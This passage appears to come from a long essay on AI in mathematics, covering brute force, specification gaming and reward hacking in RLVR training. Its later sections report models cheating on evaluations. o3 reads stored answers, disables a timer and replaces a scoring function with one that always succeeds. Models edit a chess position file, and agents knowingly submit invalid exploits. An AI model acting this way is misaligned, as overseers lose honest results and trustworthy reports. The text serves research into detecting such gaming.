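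Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Its formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18, and every coefficient except the constant term must be zero. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 equations in 120 free coefficients, and considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find a solution.

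Both figures need correcting. The formula Tao uses to count the equations gives 1,329, and 120 is the number of coefficients in one polynomial, so a map made of three has 360. The equations still outnumber the unknowns by more than three to one. When multiplied out, the map has only 16 non-zero coefficients, all whole numbers between −12 and 12. Even a searcher who knew this in advance would have more than 10⁴⁹ maps to try.

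A searcher who guessed the right symmetry would face a much smaller problem. Under this symmetry, replacing (*x*, *y*, *z*) by (*tx*, *y*/*t*, *z*/*t*²) multiplies the three outputs by 1/*t*², 1/*t* and *t*. Among maps of degree up to seven, requiring this symmetry leaves 26 coefficients instead of 360, and 36 equations instead of 1,329. There are still too many maps to list, but a computer might be able to solve the equations. Tao's count is therefore strong evidence against blind enumeration, but not against a search that uses structure.

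Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao sets out. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* = *au* + *bv* by a quadratic *Q* = *cu*² + *duv* + *ev*² gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three different linear factors, any of which could have been *L*, so three different pairs of *L* and *Q* can have the same product.

Setting the resultant of *L* and *Q* equal to 1 gives a map that never sends two nearby pairs to the same product. The resultant is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so this condition keeps the root of *L* separate from those of *Q*, and after a small change it is still clear which root belongs to *L*. A second condition fixes one suitable coefficient of the product at 1. Five numbers describe a pair, and the two conditions leave three degrees of freedom, the same number as in the product.

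The remaining step is to show that polynomial formulas in three unrestricted numbers can describe all the allowed pairs, which is true, although Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The explicit map above is this multiplication written in other coordinates.

How Claude found the map is less clear. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that it combined an intuition acquired in training with extensive computational search. The counterexample is valid however Claude found it, so its validity is no evidence that Claude had the geometric explanation.

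### Counterexamples and general proofs

The Jacobian counterexample fits Dean and Naibo's account in one respect, since "there is a map with these properties" is a Σ⁰₁ claim. Models may have been succeeding mainly on claims of this kind. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the most famous problems they had solved were almost all cases of finding counterexamples.

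Gowers doubts that models are especially suited to statements that begin with "there is". By Vinogradov's theorem, there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. Nobody would call this number a counterexample, because the hard part is proving the result for an arbitrary large odd number. Mathematicians can also write many statements either with or without "there is".

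Gowers's own explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can make many attempts that a human would think unlikely to succeed. This suits some ways of finding examples, such as going through a stock of standard ones, but it suits problems less well when the solver must judge early whether an approach is making progress. Gowers calls this ability to judge "nose" and thought that human mathematicians still had more of it, though models might catch up within a year or two. Newell and Simon identified much the same ability with intelligence.

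In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among them and found that most of the results were general proofs. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 42% came with a complete formal proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The count shows that models did more than find counterexamples. This is consistent with Gowers, who was discussing the most famous results and had said that models could prove general statements too. The count doesn't settle whether models are better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems, because that would require success rates for each. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, but nobody knows how many of the unsolved ones have counterexamples.

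Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. At ten tokens per candidate, 20 million tokens would list only two million candidates, so a model could not have written out a very large enumeration, though it could have run one as a program.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest case for Dean and Naibo came in November and involves the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). There are infinitely many of these zeros, so checking a finite number of them could not prove the hypothesis.

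The same is true of an equivalent statement about whole numbers, which Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*

for every positive whole number *n*. When *n* is 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A single exception would have disproved the hypothesis, but no number of successes could prove it. In Dean and Naibo's terms, it is a Π⁰₁ statement.

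On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and came without a paper explaining the argument. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's tools and its main mathematics library, certified that the proof was correct. They had compared its theorem with the library's statement of the hypothesis and run several independent proof checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed, as did a shortened version of about 76,000 lines that followed on 25 November.

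Alpöge and Claude did not find the proof by trying every possible text. A program that fed every text to Lean, shortest first, would eventually have found one, but even if each of 76,000 lines offered only two choices, the number of texts would have more than 22,000 digits.

This result is hard to reconcile with Dean and Naibo's account, whether or not the work was brute force. If it was, brute force has settled a statement more complex than Σ⁰₁, and if it was not, AI can contribute to mathematics by other means. The second description fits the reports better. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, and a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Dean and Naibo describe brute force as independent of subject matter,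 and give the use of concepts from unrelated fields as an example of the alternative.

Part of their case still holds. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, and solving one famous problem doesn't change that. Experts also guided the work, so the discovery was not fully automatic. But logical complexity turned out to be a poor predictor of which famous problems AI could help solve.

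The proof is also a good test of the premise that reasoning must show why its conclusion holds. Torres notes that the checks establish the result without explaining the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A guide Rubinstein wrote with AI's help had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood why. But every step of the formal proof is a deduction, so anyone who accepts the premise must deny that millions of lines of valid deduction are reasoning.

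### What "brute force" still means

Neither the Jacobian counterexample nor the Riemann proof came from brute force in the sense of trying every possibility. Dean and Naibo's examples suggest a broader meaning: any process of generating and testing that is too long for a human to follow. That definition covers much of what a fast computer does, and it groups a loop from 1 to 999 million with a search that skips nearly all of its space for good reasons.

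Newell and Simon observed that if solutions were scattered through the space at random, no search method could do better than any other except by luck. This suggests a more useful distinction, based on how much a search would slow down if someone shuffled the candidates. The less it would slow down, the more it deserves the name "brute force". A loop that counts the multiples of 3 or 7 up to 999 would take just as long, because it makes 999 tests in any order. The program that coloured the Pythagorean triples would lose nearly all its speed, because it depends on ruling out whole groups of related colourings at once.

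This makes brute force a matter of degree, and the degree can vary within one solution. A model might use a deep idea to reduce a problem to a thousand cases and then test them all blindly. But the thought experiment is hard to carry out on a language model, because nobody can shuffle the mathematical facts and ask the model to try again.

It also cannot show where the guidance came from. Gowers points out that when a model produces what looks like the result of deep thought, it may have found a similar argument in the literature and be relying on a human mathematician's thought. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to less powerful models that have seen less of the mathematical literature, to see which kinds they can solve.

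## When brute force counts as specification gaming

A solver who tests every number from 1 to 999 and answers 428 has a correct answer and good grounds for it, but the person who set the problem may have wanted something else. Whether the search is specification gaming depends on what that person wanted as well as on what the solver did.

### Outcomes and actions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

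This definition depends on the outcome, so an unexpected method alone does not count as specification gaming. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game broke expert conventions. Krakovna and colleagues treat that move as a desirable solution because AlphaGo's developers wanted the program to win. But Krakovna and colleagues also place the move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

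*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. "Did not intend" could mean "did not foresee", which would make AlphaGo's move gaming. But the paper also describes these actions as undesired, so "would not have wanted" is the fairer reading. On that reading, a loop from 1 to 999 is gaming only if the developers or users would not have wanted it.

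Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the stated objective is a reward or score, though authors draw its limits differently. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. Brute force can be task gaming without being misspecified-reward exploitation. Suppose developers want only correct answers and reward a model for finding them by enumeration. If the model later checks forty cases for a user who asked for a proof, and presents the result as one, it games the user's task even though its training reward matched what the developers wanted.

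### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They compare a stated reward *S*, which the solver receives, with an intended reward *I*, which measures what the task-setter wanted. A policy is a way of behaving, and its score is the reward it earns on average. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies *a* and *b* for which

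*S*(*a*) < *S*(*b*) and *I*(*a*) > *I*(*b*).

In other words, changing from *a* to *b* raises the stated reward and lowers the intended one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the stated reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A stated reward can also be incomplete without being hackable. One that counts the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while leaving fewer rooms clean.

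Now suppose a task-setter wants the rule behind some inputs and outputs, but the grader compares only the outputs. A model that searches for the rule finds it in 40% of tasks and gets nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.4 on both the stated reward *S* and the intended reward *I*. A model that lists the cases gets every output right but never gives a rule, so it scores 1.0 on *S* and 0 on *I*. Switching from searching to listing raises *S* and lowers *I*, so the pair is hackable. A model that lists the cases half the time and searches for the rule the other half would average 0.7 on *S* and 0.2 on *I*.

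If the task-setter wanted only the outputs, the two rewards are the same. Listing scores 1.0 on both, compared with 0.4 for looking for the rule, so listing is the better policy and is not specification gaming.

Suppose the task-setter would prefer a rule but values a complete list half as much. The list scores 0.5 on the intended reward, more than the 0.4 from looking for a rule and usually failing. Switching to the list raises both rewards, so with only these two policies to choose from, the pair of rewards is not hackable. A preference for one method is therefore not enough to make another method a form of gaming. The other method is gaming only if the task-setter loses more from the missing rule than they gain from the extra correct answers.

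"Hackable" describes a pair of rewards, not a solver's behaviour, so a solver that keeps looking for the rule isn't gaming anything, even if the pair is hackable. The label also applies very widely. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a solver can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same score. With a finite set that includes at least three sufficiently different policies, there is always a stated reward that isn't hackable with the intended reward, even though it scores some policies higher than others and doesn't rank them exactly as the intended reward does. This is the corrected version of the theorem, from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). With only two policies, a stated reward that prefers one of them must either agree with the intended reward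 or reverse it.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition starts from a reference policy, under which the stated and intended rewards must be correlated. The stated reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the intended reward than the reference policy does. In the example, the reference policy can be the search for a rule. Each of its attempts scores either 1 on both rewards or 0 on both, so the correlation is perfect. Listing maximises the stated reward but scores 0 on the intended one, while the reference policy averages 0.4. The stated reward is therefore hackable under this definition too, but it would not be if the task-setter valued the list at 0.5.

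### The argument that brute force is always gaming

Someone could argue that brute force on a reasoning problem is always specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as satisfying the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. The person who sets such a problem wants the solver to work out why the answer is right, but a solver that enumerates candidate answers gets its answer accepted without working that out.

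The weak premise concerns what task-setters want. Many people who ask for a number only want the number and have not thought about the method. Others, like Guo and colleagues when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have deliberately left the method open. In either case, a model that enumerates possible answers is not going against the task-setter's wishes.

A defender of the premise can reply that people leave many of their wishes unstated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, and the strain could eventually have broken the machine. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again. Nobody had told the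 controller to avoid those coils, because a human engineer would have known not to use them that way.

So an unstated wish can count. But the physicists could name what they stood to lose, which was a working reactor. Someone who objects to enumeration should also be able to name a loss, such as a proof, a rule that covers new cases, or evidence of a student's ability. If they got everything they needed and just find the method dull, the premise is false in their case.

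### One solver, four requests

Consider a model that always answers the divisibility question by writing a loop, testing every number up to the limit and reporting the count.

A school caretaker wants to put a sticker on each of 999 numbered lockers whose number is divisible by 3 or 7, and asks how many stickers to buy. A loop that checks every locker number gives 428, which is correct. This is not specification gaming, and a loop may even be safer than a formula if the solver is likely to forget that some numbers are divisible by both 3 and 7.

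An examiner asks the same question to find out whether the model can use inclusion–exclusion. The examiner already has the answer, so 428 is useful only as evidence of skill, and using the loop makes it misleading evidence. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a student who copies homework answers instead of learning the material. By their definition the loop is gaming, although the examiner is partly to blame for asking a question that a loop can answer. If the examiner instead wants to know whether the model can get correct answers with a computer, the loop is a fair demonstration of that.

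A scientist wants a rule for how the count depends on the limit. The model runs its loop for every limit from 1 to 999 and returns a table. Every entry is right, but the table has nothing for 1,000. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, valued its solutions because they were "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers". The solutions were short programs, and Dharna and colleagues describe how symmetries in the code led the researchers to restrict later searches and find much larger sets. A bare list of points might have hidden those symmetries. FunSearch worked by trying millions of candidates, so a long search can produce what a scientist wants if it searches through rules. A table can also help the scientist find the rule, so a model that presents its table as a table has left the work unfinished, but it games the task if it presents the table as a rule.

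Finally, suppose a user asks for the count but forbids going through the numbers one at a time, and the model runs the loop anyway. The definitions disagree about this case. The ban is part of the literal specification, so by Krakovna and colleagues' wording, the model has disobeyed an instruction and not satisfied the specification. But if the grader checks only the number, the action is unwanted and scores highly, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count as gaming.

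In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. One of the tasks it used allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones, which the scoring program did not always detect, and the resulting scores were often very high. METR left this task out of its count of reward hacking because it could not tell whether the models had broken the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it.

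### Outcome, method and honesty

Whether the model has gamed a request depends on two things, whether the task-setter got the outcome they wanted and whether the method was part of the task. Whether the model described its method truthfully is a separate question. If it tells the caretaker that it used inclusion–exclusion when it ran a loop, it has lied, but the number of stickers is still right and the model has not gamed the request.

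An honest report can sometimes make an answer incomplete rather than gamed. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model must complete several written tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. A loose check looks only for an answer of the right form to every task. A model games the test if it invents the missing answer, but not if it passes the check and notes that the description was missing. Similarly, a scientist who receives a table with the note "I found no general rule" knows what work remains.

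Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI models commonly cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear in their outputs.

However, disclosing a shortcut does not make its result useful. METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code included an accurate comment that it did "no GPU work" in this case, but METR still did not have a fast program.

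### Tampering with the checker

The same code stopped the timer from waiting for the processor to finish, so the code appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may partly explain the difference.

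The model seemed to know that METR did not want this. After it planned one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven newer agents on data problems with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. METR's 2026 report, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

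A solver using brute force submits an answer without interfering with the checker, while a tampering solver changes what the checker does or reads its stored answers. One way to tell them apart is to run the checker where the solver cannot access it or its data. The brute-forced answer 428 still passes, but o3's program no longer appears impossibly fast.

A single system can both search by brute force and tamper with how its answers are judged. FunSearch's developers told Dharna and colleagues that it once found the stored correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They find the line between tampering and other gaming imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering too. The line between brute force and tampering is clear enough, since trying many candidates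 does not require changing how they are judged.

Chess is a useful contrast because brute force has long been an accepted way to play it. In an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them. Some models cheated. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that o1-preview and others turned to Stockfish itself for help. Models also edited the file that recorded the position. When o1-preview was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, Schneier on Security).

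If a model had beaten Stockfish by examining billions of legal continuations, that would have been an ordinary victory. Rewriting the position does not win a game of chess, because a win must be reached by legal moves. Counting has no such rules, so the number of multiples of 3 or 7 up to 999 is 428 however they are counted.

Although the chess instruction left some room for doubt, people who ask for a win at chess normally mean a win under the rules, and other models in the experiment did not edit the file when given the same instruction. The doubt arises because a programmer may have a legitimate reason to edit the file, such as seeing how Stockfish handles a lost position, and because a model facing an opponent it cannot beat might think the task is a puzzle with a trick.

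### Memorised answers, shortcuts and Goodhart's law

A model can also answer 428 without any search if it saw the question and answer during training. This makes no difference to the caretaker, but the examiner learns even less about the model's skill than from a loop. If the limit changes to 998, the loop correctly gives 427, while a model that relies on memory may still answer 428.

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not guarantee it. An image classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. In the divisibility problem, a solver might notice that about three numbers in seven qualify, multiply 999 by 3/7 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives 428. For a limit of 6, the same method gives 3, but only two numbers qualify, 3 and 6.

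Two changes to the test help to distinguish these behaviours.

| What the solver does | Does it pass if it cannot reach the checker? | Is it right if the limit changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete enumeration | Yes | Yes, while the search is short enough to finish |
| Case listing | Yes | Only for limits on the list |
| Tampering with the checker | No | No |
| Recalling a memorised answer | Yes | Only if it has memorised the new answer too |
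| Using a shortcut | Yes | Sometimes |

Dharna and colleagues give the common version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is about measures, not any one solver. In a 2021 competition to build agents for the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal of bringing back an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon.

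Goodhart's law can apply to brute force even if every answer is correct. Before anyone trains a model on final answers, its share of right answers may be a fair guide to how well it reasons. Training then reinforces whatever produces right answers, including enumeration, so the share can rise without any improvement in reasoning. The share still measures accuracy exactly, but it becomes a worse guide to how the model reaches its answers.

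### The case for a narrow meaning

If every unintended method counted as specification gaming, the term would cover AlphaGo's move, an unexpected proof and a faster program as well as o3's rewritten scoring function, and it would no longer single out failures. A high rate of "gaming" could then mean that a model was inventive, dishonest or both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining reward-hacking rates from different tests into one figure, even under narrower definitions, because the rates depend on the task and on the software around the model.

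Vague requests cause a related problem. If someone asks "How many?" and later complains that they wanted a proof, the problem lies more in the request than in the solver. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed. But in most of their settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which they say suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough to follow. This is reasonable evidence, though a model could also avoid an exploit because it never noticed it.

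METR found some cases hard to classify even with full records of what the models did. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 might have learned the habit in training, but was not sure that looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.

These are good reasons not to call every surprising method gaming, but the method can still matter. The examiner lost a fair measure of skill, and the scientist who accepted a table as a rule still has no answer for 1,000. The term stays useful if it applies only when the task-setter did not get something they wanted, whether or not they asked for it. The lack of a more elegant route to the same number does not count unless the task-setter had a reason to want one. Some people will not have thought about the method until they see the answer. In that case, the request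 was unclear, and there is no good basis for accusing the solver of gaming it.

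## Why rewards for checkable answers can favour enumeration, and what changes that

In the earlier example, looking for a rule passes in 40% of tasks and listing the cases always passes. If a model uses each method half the time and a developer trains it with the group scores used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. In a large group, listing therefore scores +0.65 on average and looking for a rule scores −0.65. Training makes listing more common simply because it passes more often.

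Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same algebra to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They let α be the probability that valid reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that invalid or incomplete reasoning does. If α is greater than β, valid attempts score above zero on average and invalid ones below, so training favours valid reasoning even though the checker tests only the answer. But the proof works for any two kinds of attempt. If a model gets the divisibility count right 95% of the time by testing every number and 80% of the time by inclusion–exclusion, then by the same theorem training will favour testing every number.

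### How difficulty changes what a pass is worth

For someone who wants only the count, the harm comes from false passes. The earlier arithmetic for repeated attempts at an unsound checker applies to training too. If an attempt does what the task-setter wanted and passes with probability *p*, and passes without doing so with probability *q*, the false share of the rewarded attempts is

*q* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

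Suppose *q* is 0.01. If the model truly solves a task one time in five (*p* = 0.2), about 5% of the rewards go to false passes. That share rises to half at *p* = 0.01 and 91% at *p* = 0.001. The same shortcut can therefore account for little of the reward on easy tasks but most of it on hard ones.

The group scores add to this effect. If four attempts out of sixteen pass, each scores +1.7, but a single pass out of sixteen scores +3.9. Rare passes therefore get the strongest push, and at *p* = 0.001 most of them are false. (About 84% of groups at that level contain no pass at all, and teach the model nothing.)

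Whether the false share then grows depends on how the model learns. If each update multiplied the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, the share would stay at 91% while the pass rate climbed towards 100%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simple model with one adjustable score for each of three outputs: a right one, a wrong one that passes and a wrong one that fails. In that model, the false share grows whenever false passes outnumber true ones (*q* > *p*). They don't suggest that every neural network behaves this way.

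### Where the formula misleads

The claim that harder tasks reward shortcuts more assumes that *q* stays the same as *p* falls. This is reasonable for blind guesses at a three-digit answer, which succeed equally often however hard the problem is. It is also reasonable for case listing when the model can see the cases, because copying them takes no more skill when the rule behind them is obscure. The assumption is less safe for honest mistakes in programs, because a harder problem may give a wrong program more ways to fail. If *q* falls in proportion to *p*, the share doesn't change.

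Giving wrong answers a large share of the rewards does little harm if the rewarded ones have nothing in common. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and a random 1% of wrong ones. If only one answer in a thousand is right (*p* = 0.001), 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Right answers still earn more on average, because a wrong answer has only a 1% chance of passing. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in an idealised version of the training, accuracy rises as long as the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

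Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a checker that also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it before a sound calculation, and its true accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with an accurate checker. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

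Ordinary weak tests may do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding one group for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks the two groups finished 0.20 points apart, and the share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps. The models were already writing the same wrong programs before training. The result shows that models can be rewarded for wrong programs throughout training without learning to write more of them, though Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

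Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Case listing is easy to reproduce, since a model that has done it once can do it again on the next task.

### Gaming before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared finished models in eight settings. One is the test with the empty task file. In others, a customer service agent can withhold a rating link from angry customers, a sales agent can log invalid sales to reach a quota, and a programmer is given a set of tests, one of which is wrong. The models included four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning and one from after, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1.

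The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The mean rise was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. The smallest rise came from a pair whose "before" model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, which made that model a weak baseline.

These settings measure gaming in general, not enumeration. The programming problems come closest, because a program can usually pass the incorrect test only by storing a special output for that input. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because some models trained against learned judges as well. Some models from before reinforcement learning struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat, so part of the increase in gaming may come from greater ability. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or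 had taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of effort gamed more at the higher level, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to find false passes by studying the logs of a training run if the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The result holds even if the logs include every prompt, response and verdict, and all of the model's parameters.

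The proof compares a possible world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, and training depends only on those verdicts, so the two runs produce identical records. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither. A similar argument shows that no method that uses only this record can be guaranteed to make false passes rarer without also making correct answers rarer.

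The theorem rules out finding false passes from reward curves and other statistics alone. It allows any accepted answer to be the wrong one and excludes knowledge of the task. A person with that knowledge can read a program that returns 0 for *n* = 22 and see that it is wrong, because 3 is divisible by 3. The authors accept that using such knowledge can overcome this limit.

Another solution is to audit some accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. They first taught the model a mixture of correct answers, false passes (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and failures. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits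 to push the model away from known false passes, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover all the false passes, so this encouraging result goes beyond what they proved.

### New reasoning or better aim

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to reason in new ways or makes them better at finding answers they could already reach with repeated attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their base models on pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of problems, a large base model was ahead by about 9% at 128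 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more efficient without adding new reasoning, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the correct numerical answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. On 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning, so luck explains little of its success on these problems.

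Wen and colleagues still objected that pass@*k* credits correct answers even when the reasoning is bad. When they counted only attempts whose working another language model judged valid, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* up to 1,024. This supports their theorem, but it relies on an automated judge, whereas Yue and colleagues checked a small number of attempts by hand.

The evidence for crossovers is weaker than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models and found no crossover that survived a correction for multiple comparisons. The length limit on answers had a large effect. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their base model, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

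Yang also traced the real losses at large *k* to the 2% to 3% of hard problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Results improved on most of the hard problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that falling pass@*k* doesn't imply an absence of new reasoning. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But the extra training can make the model's attempts more alike, which hurts performance on other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult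 tests rose above the base model's.

The clearest evidence of new methods comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) taught a model to simplify strings of letters by fixed rules, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. The original model solved no problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a".

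So RLVR can produce procedures that the original model practically never completes, although often it only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and reports that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. If each step of a twenty-step solution succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time, so the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before without having learned a new kind of step.

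The same worry about enumeration arises whichever side of the dispute is right. If a base model already lists cases or guesses sometimes, training only has to make it do so more often.

### Remedies and their costs

Hidden test cases lower *q*, because a stored table of outputs fails on inputs it doesn't cover. But good tests are hard to write. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected a correct solution. Zhang's larger test set removed the inflated reward but did little to improve ability, so its main benefit was a more accurate score. Hidden tests also lose their value if a model can submit repeatedly and learn from each verdict.

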